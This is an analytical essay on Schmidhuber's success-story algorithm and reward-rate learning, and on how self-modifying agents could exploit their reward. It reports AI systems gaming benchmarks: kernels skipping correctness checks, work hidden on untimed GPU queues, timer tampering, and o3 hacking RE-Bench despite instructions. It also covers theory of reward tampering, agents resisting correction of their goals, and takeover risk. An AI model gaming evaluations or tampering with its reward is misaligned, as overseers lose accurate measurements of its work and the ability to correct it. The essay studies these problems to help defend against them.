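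These criteria need exact ties, which an agent that learns from noisy rewards can never confirm, however much data it collects. In Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy has a good start and a long-run average of 2, and a rival has a poor start and an average of 2 + *θ*. The first policy is better if *θ* is exactly zero, but the rival is better if *θ* is even slightly positive. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm that treats near-ties as ties, which still lets the agent learn to choose correctly with a probability of error that shrinks towards zero.

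Their analysis also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no early mistake is permanent. Hutter objects to such assumptions because some losses in the real world, such as losing an arm, are irreversible. If a robot wrecks itself by driving into a canal in its first week, it keeps losing reward from then on, so the loss doesn't average out over time.

Discounting close to 1 has become a practical way to charge a system for time without letting speed outweigh success. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model succeeds with probability *p* and its correct answers take *L* steps on average, its discounted reward is approximately

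*p* × (1 − (1 − *γ*)(*L* − 1)).

As *γ* approaches 1, the term with *L* shrinks, so the ranking depends on *p* and length only breaks ties. Reward per step can instead favor a quick answer that is usually wrong. Suppose a model can guess at step 2 and be right 30% of the time, or reason until step 10 and always be right. The average reward per step is 0.15 for the guess and 0.10 for the careful answer. With *γ* = 0.99, the discounted reward is 0.30 for the guess and 0.91 for the careful answer, but with *γ* = 0.8 the guess again scores higher, at 0.24 to 0.13. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible from an endless supply of questions should prefer guessing, but someone with only one question should prefer the careful answer.

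On a set of school mathematics problems, discounting cut one model's average answer from 218 tokens (word fragments) to 170 and another's from 125 to 109, with almost no change in accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues had to find a suitable discount by trial. They reported the setting that gave the shortest answers without lowering accuracy in training. In a further test, stronger discounting reduced accuracy.

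SSA has the opposite problem to the long-run average. It measures rates over finite stretches, so it sometimes gives early losses too much weight. Suppose a robot has been earning 0.5 points an hour and makes a change, after which it earns nothing for 20 hours and then 1 point an hour. Its average rate since the change passes 0.5 only after 40 hours. If SSA evaluates the change at hour 30, the rate is 10/30, so SSA undoes a change that would have doubled the robot's hourly reward. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that the procedure "appears greedy", but answer that the policy can learn to postpone its evaluations. Until it does, SSA will undo some of the changes that are best in the long run.

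### When opportunities shrink

The 1997 paper describes the learner's goal differently from the 1994 report. At any moment, the learner is supposed to make its average reward over the rest of its life exceed its average so far. This differs from getting as much reward as possible. If the future offers less reward than the past, a robot may get as much as it can and still fall short of its earlier average.

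Suppose an easy task gives the robot 5 points by step 10 and then runs out. The robot changes its policy to take on a harder task and earns 10 points over the next 40 steps. At the evaluation that follows, SSA keeps the change only if the reward rate since the change is higher than the rate before it.

| | Change made at step 10 | Change made at step 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before the change | 5/10 = 0.5 | 5/40 = 0.125 |
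| Rate in the 40 steps after it | 10/40 = 0.25 | 10/40 = 0.25 |
| Result | SSA undoes the change | The change survives |

The old policy would have earned nothing in those 40 steps, so the change gained 10 points in both cases. It survives in the second case only because the robot first spent 30 steps earning nothing, which lowered the average the change had to beat. The change survives if the robot makes it after step 20, when the earlier average is below 0.25. Greater early luck blocks modest improvements for longer. If the easy task had paid 500 points instead of 5, the robot would have had to wait until after step 2,000.

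The error corrects itself, but the robot loses reward in the meantime. After SSA undoes the early change at step 50, the robot has 15 points and goes back to earning nothing, so its lifetime average falls from 0.3 towards zero. If it makes the same change again after step 60, and the harder task is still available, SSA keeps it.

SSA's weakness is wider than the limitation Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge, which concerns environments where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. In the example, opportunities get worse only once, and the learner has a good response to them, but SSA rejects it.

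Schmidhuber expected that when the task changed, SSA would remove earlier modifications, newest first, until the policy held knowledge useful for both the old task and the new one. That works if the outdated modifications are the newest ones on the stack. In the example, the newest modification suits the new task, and removing it restores a policy designed for a task that no longer exists.

The 1997 experiment on computing functions largely avoided this trap, because harder functions came only as the learner's reward rate rose.

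A harder test was a pursuit game in which each of three agents was both predator and prey, receiving 1 point for catching its prey and −1 for being caught. As the others learned, each agent's task became harder. The agents still accumulated surviving modifications because their rewards, although negative over the long run, became less and less negative. An agent can therefore maintain a success story under worsening conditions if it improves fast enough to compensate. It probably helped that the agents started out unskilled and had a low standard to beat.

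### One history and many possible causes

Even when opportunities are stable on average, a single life gives weak evidence about what caused a gain. Suppose parcels arrive at random and the robot has long averaged exactly 0.5 points an hour. A change that has no effect still has a 38% probability of passing an evaluation after 10 hours. A harmful change that cuts the average to 0.4 has a 21% probability of passing after 10 hours, and about 5% if the first evaluation comes after 100 hours.

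Waiting longer helps SSA detect harmful changes, but it does little against useless ones, which still pass nearly half the time after 100 hours. Repeated evaluations work better, because a useless change will eventually be followed by a period of low reward, and SSA will then remove it. But if a real improvement follows the useless change before then, it also raises the reward rate measured since the useless change, and SSA becomes unlikely to remove either.

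Outside events cause larger errors. Suppose demand doubles in December, raising the robot's rate from 0.5 to 1 point an hour, and returns to normal in January. The robot makes a useless change on 1 December. In mid-December it makes a real improvement that raises its income by 20% in any season. In January it earns 0.6 points an hour, more than the 0.5 it would earn without the improvement, but SSA compares the average rate since the improvement with the rate of 1 in the first half of December. About a week into January that average falls to 1, and SSA undoes the improvement. SSA keeps the useless change because it compares the rate since 1 December with November's rate of 0.5.

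Schmidhuber anticipated this kind of mistake. He observed that somebody might be punished tomorrow for scratching an ear ten years ago and have no chance of discovering the true reason. In his view, a change that is useful only by chance is not a catastrophe. He argued that such a change typically survives because later, truly useful changes more than make up for it, and that the system can always reverse it with a further modification.

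The reply works in principle. If a surviving change lowers the robot's reward rate by 0.05 points an hour, reversing it raises the rate by as much, and under steady conditions the reversal should pass its own test in the long run. But the system has to find the reversal first, and SSA doesn't guide that search. The robot also keeps losing points until the change is reversed.

Schmidhuber's other defence is that the system has no alternative. Without prior knowledge, it cannot tell whether its reward changed because the task did or because of something it did itself long ago. Any other learner with the same single history would face the same uncertainty. This is true if the learner can assume nothing about its surroundings, but a learner that knows a little can do much better. A robot could alternate between the old policy and the new one each day and compare their average rewards. The December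 rush would raise both averages, and the exhausted task would show up as a zero for the old policy. The comparison is sound only if one day's deliveries have little effect on the next day's. A robot's owner may well know this, but Schmidhuber's system was designed not to assume it.

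## How can the measured rate rise without better work?

SSA measures the total reward so far and the time. The delivery robot can raise the ratio of reward to time by delivering more parcels an hour, which is what its owner wants. But the ratio also rises if the robot receives points it didn't earn through deliveries, or if it works during hours that aren't counted. A policy that influences when SSA takes its measurements may also benefit from having one taken at a lucky moment.

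Schmidhuber and colleagues explained how they measured time and when they evaluated changes, but not how a system might exploit those choices. Their papers give the rule, and some arithmetic with the robot example shows how an exploit affects it.

### Points that no work earned

A robot that can write to its own parcel count can add points without delivering anything. The size of its hatch limits how many points it can gain by luck, but a forged entry can be as large as the counter can store. Six lucky parcels protected the robot's earlier change from SSA for 12 hours. If the rate before the change were again half a point an hour, a forged entry of a million points would protect a change for two million hours, or about 228 years.

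An agent can also earn reward for something easier than the task. In the 1994 writing task, the system collected 1.41 million points without self-modification, about a million of them from variable 0, which was correct after every reset. Schmidhuber noted that the system received these points even when it wrote nothing.

That unearned reward did no harm because it came in at nearly the same rate under every policy. SSA keeps a change if *B*/*b* > *A*/*a*, where *A* and *a* are the reward and time before the change, and *B* and *b* are the reward and time after it. A steady unearned reward of *c* points per step adds *c* to both sides, so the result stays the same. Unearned reward distorts the comparison only if a change to the policy can bring in more of it. If the experimenter had rewarded every write instruction instead of every correct variable, SSA would have kept changes that made the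 policy write rubbish faster.

### Time that the clock leaves out

Schmidhuber wanted the reward rate to include all the time a system spends on learning, but someone still has to decide how to count that time. He found the computer's own record of processor time "somewhat unreliable", so he instead counted one time step for each operation that handled the full set of probabilities for one position in the program. These operations were choosing an instruction, choosing each of its arguments, and saving or restoring old probabilities on the stack. Nothing else added to the measured time. He called the rule somewhat inelegant, but it kept the measured time roughly proportional to the real computing time.

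The rule suited that system because its instructions were all short. An addition counted as four steps, one for choosing the instruction and three for its arguments, and executing it took almost no real time. A policy therefore could not do much uncounted work between steps.

For larger problems, though, Schmidhuber suggested instructions that are whole programs, such as a learning algorithm for a neural network. Under the same rule, choosing one of these would add no more to the measured time than choosing an addition, even if it then ran for an hour. He did not propose using that rule with such instructions, and the 1997 paper states that time keeps running during a complicated analysis. If a designer added long instructions but kept the old clock, the measured time would no longer include all the time the agent spent on analysis.

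In their 1997 maze experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues made a smaller omission. Their reported results counted the agent's forward steps and rotations but not jumps within its program, because a real robot takes far longer to move than to execute a jump. The omission is harmless as long as that difference in time remains.

To see what a larger gap would do, suppose the clock counted every hour before a change but misses a share *u* of the hours after it. SSA then divides the new reward by (1 − *u*)*b* instead of *b*, and it keeps the change if

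*B*/*b* > (1 − *u*) × *A*/*a*.

If the clock misses half of the elapsed time, SSA can keep a change that cuts the true rate almost in half. Suppose the robot delivers 10 parcels an hour and its clock runs only while its wheels turn. It then starts parking for half of every hour to plan its routes, and deliveries fall to 6 an hour. The clock records only half an hour for those 6 parcels, so the measured rate rises to 12 an hour and SSA keeps the change. Dividing reward by time was supposed to prevent this kind of excessive planning.

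### Programs that only looked faster

The best-documented cases of exploiting a time-based score come from AI systems that write code for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. The AI system receives a working GPU program, called a kernel, and has to write a faster one. The usual score is the original's running time divided by the new program's, so a program that produces correct output in a third of the time scores 3. The systems below don't use SSA, but they are also scored on work per unit time.

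In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote kernels and improved them over many rounds. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times, although the median over all 250 tasks was only 1.34. Outside testers could not confirm the claims. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Accurate timing does not prevent this, because the evaluator gives credit for work the program may not have done.

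Sakana's revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), measured the effect of such loopholes. The researchers ran a system of this kind on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public collection of kernel-writing problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known flaws. Individual programs had reached false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the flawed tasks may also have removed some real gains, so the drop is not an exact measure of cheating.

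Some of the flaws were in the tasks themselves. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench checked programs on random inputs, and that the output of some functions barely changes across those inputs. One task subtracts 2 from each input and replaces negative results with zero. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, a program that always returns zero passes, even though it is wrong for an input of 5. Another task converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and takes their average. For a list of *n* numbers the answer is always 1/*n*, so a program that returns 1/*n* without computing the shares is correct for every input. Whether that counts as cheating depends on whether the task's author wanted the answer or a fast way to compute shares.

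In a second project, programs did all the work, but the timer missed most of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with the measured speedup as its reward. A GPU can process several queues of work at once, and KernelBench timed only the main one. In an early version of the project, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to other queues. The overall measured speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster. To show that speedup with no real gain, a program must leave 17/18, or about 94%, of its running time untimed.

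*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains that when a program runs its computation outside the main queue, a timer restricted to that queue records little more than the time needed to launch the work. The correctness check could not catch this because the answers were right. The computation may have finished by the time the evaluator examines the output.

A large score can come from a real improvement, however. Li and colleagues also report a 64-fold speedup on a task that multiplies two matrices, one of which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The original program multiplied all the zeros, and the new one skipped them. An evaluator given only the final ratio can't distinguish this improvement from a hidden queue.

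The exploits that Li and colleagues and *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, describe affect both parts of the fraction:

| Exploit | Part affected | What the evaluator records | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a stored answer | Work | A new computation | Copies an earlier result |
| Shrinking the problem | Work | The full task | Solves a smaller one |
| Postponing the computation | Time | Almost no time | Computes only when the evaluator checks the answer |
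| Using another queue | Time | Almost no time | Computes where the timer does not look |
| Replacing the timer | Time | A false reading | Takes as long as before |

In one sophisticated case, a program did the calculation on a first, untimed run and left the correct result in memory. It had recorded its instructions in such a way that the timed repetitions did no work.

*SOL-ExecBench* checks every submission for timer tampering and hidden work. New exploits still emerge occasionally, so a person also reviews any program proposed as a new scoring baseline. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests code for another manufacturer's processors, also has to guard against timer tampering and hidden work.

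METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour on longer research tasks in 2025. One task asked the model to speed up a script that trains a language model, while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, which describes an attempt to repeat the finding, calls this the most hackable task in the set. According to the version that BlueDot published, METR reported very high rates of hacking on this task, and OpenAI's o3 stood out across the whole set for exploiting details of the evaluation.

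Telling the model not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's comparison of several instructions. The model hacked in 80% of runs with the original wording, 70% when METR asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when METR asked it to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended. The percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests that METR ran each version only about twenty times, so the differences may be chance. Li and colleagues likewise concluded that instructions alone would not protect their timer, and changed the timer instead.

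If an SSA learner found one of these exploits, its reward rate would rise at once and stay high. SSA would keep the change for the same reason it keeps a faster algorithm.

### Choosing when to be tested

A system may also gain from influencing when SSA compares the rates. The 1994 version makes no comparisons during a self-modification, which ends only when the policy selects a special instruction. Until then, the unfinished change and all the older ones stay in effect.

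In the 1997 version of this learner, SSA doesn't run after a self-modification ends until a certain number of non-zero rewards have arrived. The policy can set this number, although Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed it at five in the experiment on computing functions. They acknowledge that a self-modification can in this way "temporarily protect the learner" from evaluation.

One of Schmidhuber's two replies to the worry about delay was that SSA counts waiting time in the rate. This is true, so a policy cannot improve its average simply by putting off the test. If the robot wastes ten hours, those hours are still in the denominator when SSA finally runs.

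The reply does not cover a test that comes at a favourable moment. Take again the robot that averages 0.5 points an hour from parcels arriving at random, and a change that either has no effect or lowers the average to 0.4. The chance of passing the next evaluation depends on what triggers it:

| When SSA evaluates | Useless change passes | Harmful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 hours | 38% | 21% |
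| When the fifth point arrives | 56% | 37% |
| When the first point arrives | 63% | 55% |

The old policy would need ten hours on average to earn five points, so the first two rows allow about the same amount of evidence. But an evaluation triggered by a point always comes just after a success, never partway through a long gap between points. When the policy triggers an evaluation after a single point, more than half of these harmful changes pass.

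The advantage shrinks in practice. In the 1997 experiment, the earlier stretch also ended with a reward, and if both stretches contain five rewards, a useless change passes exactly half the time. Later evaluations can remove a change that passed by luck. A lucky moment helps even less in the 1994 version, because SSA compares the rates again after the next instruction. The robot also earns no points for having its changes survive, so SSA does not directly reward a habit of early testing.

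Schmidhuber's other reply was that the expected delay stays finite because no instruction's probability can fall below a fixed minimum, which was 0.001 in his experiments. With that minimum, the instruction that ends a self-modification comes up after at most 1,000 instructions on average, compared with about 19 at the start, when all 19 instructions were equally likely. The chance of waiting more than 5,000 instructions is below 1%. This delay is very short in a life of a billion time steps, so the reply is sound for the 1994 design.

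It works less well for other designs. The limit is on the number of instructions, not hours, so 1,000 instructions that each took a week would take 19 years. A policy written as ordinary code, with no random choice of instructions, need not have a limit.

The 1997 rule has a further gap, because a change that stops the rewards also stops the evaluations. When the system was computing functions, it earned nothing for a wrong answer and could not modify itself again until it had received the required rewards. Each choice keeps a minimum probability, again 0.001, so a correct answer should turn up eventually. But if the answer depends on four particular choices, and each has fallen to the minimum, it turns up about once in 10¹² attempts. The whole experiment had about 10⁸ trials, so the expected delay would be finite but far longer than the system's life.

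Schmidhuber and colleagues do not report such a stall, and their system learned the functions. The gradual increase in difficulty probably kept some reward coming in. The danger is greater in a task where one bad change can cut off all reward.

### When the exploit sets the standard

An exploit that pays for a long time has a second effect. It raises the rate that every later change has to beat.

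Suppose the robot earns 50 points in its first 100 hours. At hour 100 it learns to leave all its parcels at the first door on the street, and from then on earns 1 point an hour. SSA compares this with the earlier rate of 0.5 points an hour and keeps the change.

At hour 300 the robot goes back to delivering to the right doors, using a new route that earns 0.7 points an hour. This is 40% more than it originally earned from correct deliveries, and the owner would be pleased. But SSA compares the new rate with the rate between hours 100 and 300, which is 200/200 = 1. Because 0.7 is lower, SSA undoes the change at the next evaluation and restores the exploit.

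A change that replaces the exploit with honest work can survive only if it earns more than 1 point an hour. Changes that build on the exploit can meet this condition more easily. For instance, SSA would keep a shorter route to the first door because it would raise the rate above 1, but the improvement would only make the exploit more productive.

Suppose instead that the robot does not try the honest route, and that the owner notices the problem at hour 1,100. From then on the counter gives no points for parcels at the wrong door. The robot still has the habit and now earns nothing. Even if SSA evaluates continually, it takes a long time to react:

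| Hour | Rate since the exploit began | Rate before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000/1,000 = 1.00 | 0.50 | The exploit survives |
| 1,600 | 1,000/1,500 = 0.67 | 0.50 | The exploit survives |
| 2,100 | 1,000/2,000 = 0.50 | 0.50 | SSA undoes the exploit |

After 1,000 hours of false income, SSA needs another 1,000 hours without income to remove the cause of that income. Removal may take even longer if evaluations happen only after non-zero rewards, as in the 1997 experiment on functions, because a robot that earns nothing triggers no evaluations.

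In general, let the old policy earn *r* points an hour. The exploit earns *e* an hour for *n* hours, and after the owner closes it, the same behaviour earns *c*, which is less than *r*. The further delay before SSA removes the exploit is

*n* × (*e* − *r*)/(*r* − *c*).

The delay grows in proportion to how long the exploit lasted and how far it exceeded the honest rate. An exploit that earned 10 points an hour instead of 1 would remain for another 19,000 hours. The delay depends just as much on what the robot earns after the owner closes the exploit. If the robot still earns 0.4 points an hour by accident, SSA takes 5,000 hours to remove the exploit, because the drop below the old rate is small. If the owner instead deducts a point for every hour of wrong deliveries, SSA takes about 333 hours.

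Meanwhile, the old income still blocks real improvements. Suppose that at hour 1,200, when the robot is earning nothing, it tries the better route, which earns 0.7 points an hour. SSA rejects the change because the average since hour 100 is still 1,000/1,100, or 0.91 points an hour. SSA would accept the change only if the robot made it after about hour 1,529, when the average has fallen below 0.7.

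If it makes the change at hour 1,600, the change survives, but it only overrides the exploit, which stays beneath it on the stack. The reward rate of 0.7 from honest deliveries keeps the average since hour 100 above 0.5 from then on, so SSA does not remove the exploit. If a bad month later leads SSA to undo the new route, the robot goes back to leaving parcels at the first door.

Schmidhuber and colleagues wrote that "no bias shift is safe forever", meaning that SSA can still remove any change to the policy. This protects against changes that survived by luck, since SSA can remove them once the luck ends. But the researchers added that useful changes become almost certain to survive if they keep contributing to faster reward. An exploit that keeps producing faster reward meets that condition as well as a real improvement does, and the longer it does so, the harder it becomes for SSA to remove.

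## Would a self-modifying agent choose to tamper with its own reward?

A self-modifying agent can start tampering with its reward by accident, and SSA will keep the tampering for as long as it raises the measured reward rate. Suppose one sequence of five instructions would overwrite the robot's parcel count, and the policy picks at random among 19 instructions, as the 1994 system did at the start. The sequence then comes up about once in 2.5 million tries. Schmidhuber's main runs lasted a billion time steps, so a random policy would have produced it many times if the instructions had been able to change the count. SSA would then have kept any change that made the sequence more likely. This requires neither intention nor any representation of the counter in the policy.

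A planning agent, by contrast, tampers only if it foresees the gain and values it. It uses a model of its surroundings to predict what each course of action would lead to, then picks the one it values most. It can work out that overwriting the count would raise the number and do so at the first attempt, even if this takes ten instructions that a random policy would hit on about once in six trillion tries. But a planner that values delivered parcels, rather than the count of them, gains nothing from a false count.

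Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would bring high reward and acting on it. A program that steers its boat in circles to collect points in a racing game is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward to reason about. A language model that refrains from cheating on a test only because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

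### Agents that can alter their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what an ideal planner would do if it could change its own observations. They based their agents on AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. They added a "delusion box" to the environment, meaning any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs just before it receives them. For the delivery robot, this might be a chip between the counter and the learning program that the robot can set to pass on any number.

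Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, as part of its observation. With the box it can give itself 1 every time. It doesn't know at first whether such a box exists, so let *P* be the probability it assigns to that, and let *m* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *Pm* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

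*P* > 1/(2 − *m*).

Before switching, a robot that earns half the maximum reward has to be about 67% sure that the chip works. One that earns 90% has to be 91% sure, because it has less to gain. Only an agent that already earns the maximum has no reason to switch.

Ring and Orseau considered three other planners. One has a goal that it recognises from its observations, so it can set the box to show that the goal has been reached. Another tries to predict its observations, so it can feed itself a predictable sequence. The third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, and it avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that these arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. It is still hard to avoid the conclusion that the reinforcement learning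 agent would use the box, because it maximises a number that it can set.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau analyse a special case in which the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that receives zero reward for ever. Once the agent has set the box to 1, it can lose reward only by losing its code. Its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive. The robot would stop delivering parcels but would still watch for anyone coming to remove the chip.

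### Three ways to judge a change of goal

The delusion box changes only an agent's inputs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can change their own goal. The goal is a utility function, which scores each history of actions and observations from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these scores. At each step it chooses both an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will have at the next step.

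Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by submitting a command instead of a move. Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it calculates the value of a possible future.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function. An ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself, while a realistic agent takes into account that a modified policy will act differently.

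In symbols, let *u*ₜ be the present utility function, *π* the present policy, and *u*ₜ₊₁ and *π*ₜ₊₁ the ones that the agent's action selects for the next step. *V* is the value of everything that follows, which the hedonistic agent calculates with its future utility functions and the others with *u*ₜ. The value of an action is the expected value of:

- *u*ₜ₊₁ + *γV*(*π*) for the hedonistic agent
- *u*ₜ + *γV*(*π*) for the ignorant agent
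- *u*ₜ + *γV*(*π*ₜ₊₁) for the realistic agent.

Suppose the robot's utility is 1 for each step with a delivery and 0 otherwise, and it delivers on half of all steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted utility is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The robot can replace this utility function with the constant 1, after which it would park and deliver nothing.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
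|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic robot reaches a value of 10, the highest possible with this discount factor. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the goal in this way is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever has happened before. Afterwards every action scores 1, so the agent's behaviour in the world can be arbitrarily bad. In the worst case it resembles Ring and Orseau's survival agent and acts only to keep receiving its false scores.

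The ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it modifies itself, so it may leave itself alone or adopt a harmful policy without preferring it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers who treat the agent as separate from its environment will typically build ignorant agents.

The realistic agent is safe in the sense that, if it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. A policy that would do worse in some possible situation lowers the expected score, so an agent that maximises that score doesn't select it. Hibbard had already proved that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Everitt and colleagues went further and proved that the safety result holds for every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as running the same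 decisions on faster code.

Their theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to. It also implies that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected score.

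### Small errors that grow

The realistic agent also has to be a perfect maximiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when it is not. Their agent makes choices whose expected discounted value may fall short of the best by a small amount, *ε*. With unlimited self-modification, the value that such an agent can expect to lose from step *t* onwards may be as large as

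min(*ε*/*γ*^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − *γ*)).

The second term is the most the agent can lose. The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss 100 steps ahead counts today for only 0.6% of its size. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 today may therefore switch, 100 steps from now, to a policy that loses 1.7 from then on. After about 150 steps the possible loss reaches the maximum of 20, and the agent may have stopped pursuing its original goal entirely. With a discount factor of 0.99 this takes about 920 steps, so agents that look further ahead deteriorate more slowly.

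The loss from other imperfections has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If the agent maximises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.4 with a discount factor of 0.95. The loss from errors in its beliefs or discount factor is also limited, because a perfect maximiser doesn't adopt policies that look worse by its own slightly wrong knowledge.

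These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every agent to do this badly. Their model also leaves out outside correction, which SSA provides as long as the counter still counts deliveries.

### When the goal is the reward itself

An agent can keep its goal and still tamper with its reward if the goal is to receive reward. A realistic robot whose utility is the number of points it receives won't replace that goal with the constant 1, because a future self that scored everything 1 would stop collecting points. But it will install a chip that supplies endless points, because its present utility function gives that future the highest possible score. It will then protect both the chip and the goal that makes the chip valuable.

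Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theorem stops the chess agent from rewriting its utility function, but not from altering the chess program so that it gives reward without a win. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's later proof-based design, would still use the delusion box. Hibbard's remedy is to define utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its raw observations.

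SSA has no utility function and makes no forecasts, but its test resembles the hedonistic agent's calculation in that it scores the time after a change with whatever counter is in place by then. If a change replaces an accurate counter with one that overcounts, SSA uses the inflated count to decide whether to keep the change. To get the realistic agent's protection, a designer would have to score the new behaviour with the old counter.

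Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an intelligent agent can't determine from its observations what its reward is meant to stand for. For example, every time a delivery robot has earned a point, a parcel has reached a door and the number in its counter has gone up. The robot's goal might be the delivery or the number. Everything the robot learns about its goal reaches it as a number, so no observation can rule out that the number is the goal.

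The robot can, however, test whether it gets points without deliveries. Suppose it earns half a point per step and assigns a 10% chance to the hypothesis that the number is what counts. If that hypothesis is true, the chip would earn it an extra half point per step. The expected gain over the next 1,000 steps is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 points, while the robot gives up half a point to run a one-step test. The test succeeds, so the robot concludes that deliveries were unnecessary and keeps the chip.

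Cohen and colleagues need several assumptions to reach this conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses, and it must rationally weigh what it could gain or lose from an experiment. It must not start with a strong bias towards the intended goal, and it must lose little by running the test. It must also be able to interfere with the reward and outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it.

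If all this holds, the consequences could be severe, because an agent that controls its reward can nearly always make that control slightly more secure. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying such an agent, if sufficiently advanced, "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

Each assumption is open to challenge. A designer might build in a bias towards the intended goal, roughly as Hibbard proposes. A short planning horizon could also make the test not worth running. A robot that looks only one step ahead would still lose half a point by testing, but its expected gain would be only 0.05. Cohen and colleagues discuss short horizons, imitating people and avoiding risk as possible remedies, among others, but have concerns about all of them. The most basic objection is that a system trained with reward may never become a planner that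 pursues reward.

### Does reward become the learner's aim?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a self-modifying agent usually won't choose to tamper with its own reward. He is discussing policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network so that choices that led to reward become more likely. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts litter in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as recognising litter, reaching for it and finding the bin. Training can't strengthen thoughts about the button if the robot wasn't having any.

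The robot may later learn what the button does. It can then predict that pressing the button would strengthen the habit of pressing it, and that this habit would lead it to leave litter on the streets. If its existing routines steer it towards clean streets, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent reasons the same way, except that training has given the robot the goal of clearing litter instead of reward.

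Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim for reward, though many people had assumed it must. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't generally aim for that. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selection favours reaching red objects as strongly as earning reward.

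This argument is compatible with Ring and Orseau's. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, because it is defined as a reward maximiser. He claims that ordinary training doesn't produce anything like AIXI by default. He also concedes that a robot that pressed the button by accident early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

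For a system that selects on reward rate, that concession matters more than the main argument. SSA's learners found their improvements by accident, and SSA has no mechanism for delaying dangerous accidents until the policy can foresee their effects. Turner is right that SSA selects for reward and deliveries together, but this holds only until some change raises the reward count without deliveries. A policy consisting entirely of useful delivery routines could then lose those routines without ever having represented reward.

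The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes a learner from the target states the learner acts to bring about. Once training ends, the metric no longer influences the agent. But an agent that never stops learning pursues its target states while the metric is still shaping it. Schmidhuber's system learned for its whole life, so even a policy that reliably aimed at deliveries would still have been kept or discarded according to its reward rate.

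Turner's argument is also weaker for language models, which are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He noted in the essay that he had not analysed this case. He later accepted that thoughts about reward could arise in such models early enough for training to strengthen those thoughts, and said the question was empirical.

### Testing language models for reward-seeking

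A model that tries to please its grader, the evaluator that scores its outputs, behaves identically to one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, changes what a model believes about the grader and measures reward-seeking by how far the model's behaviour then changes.

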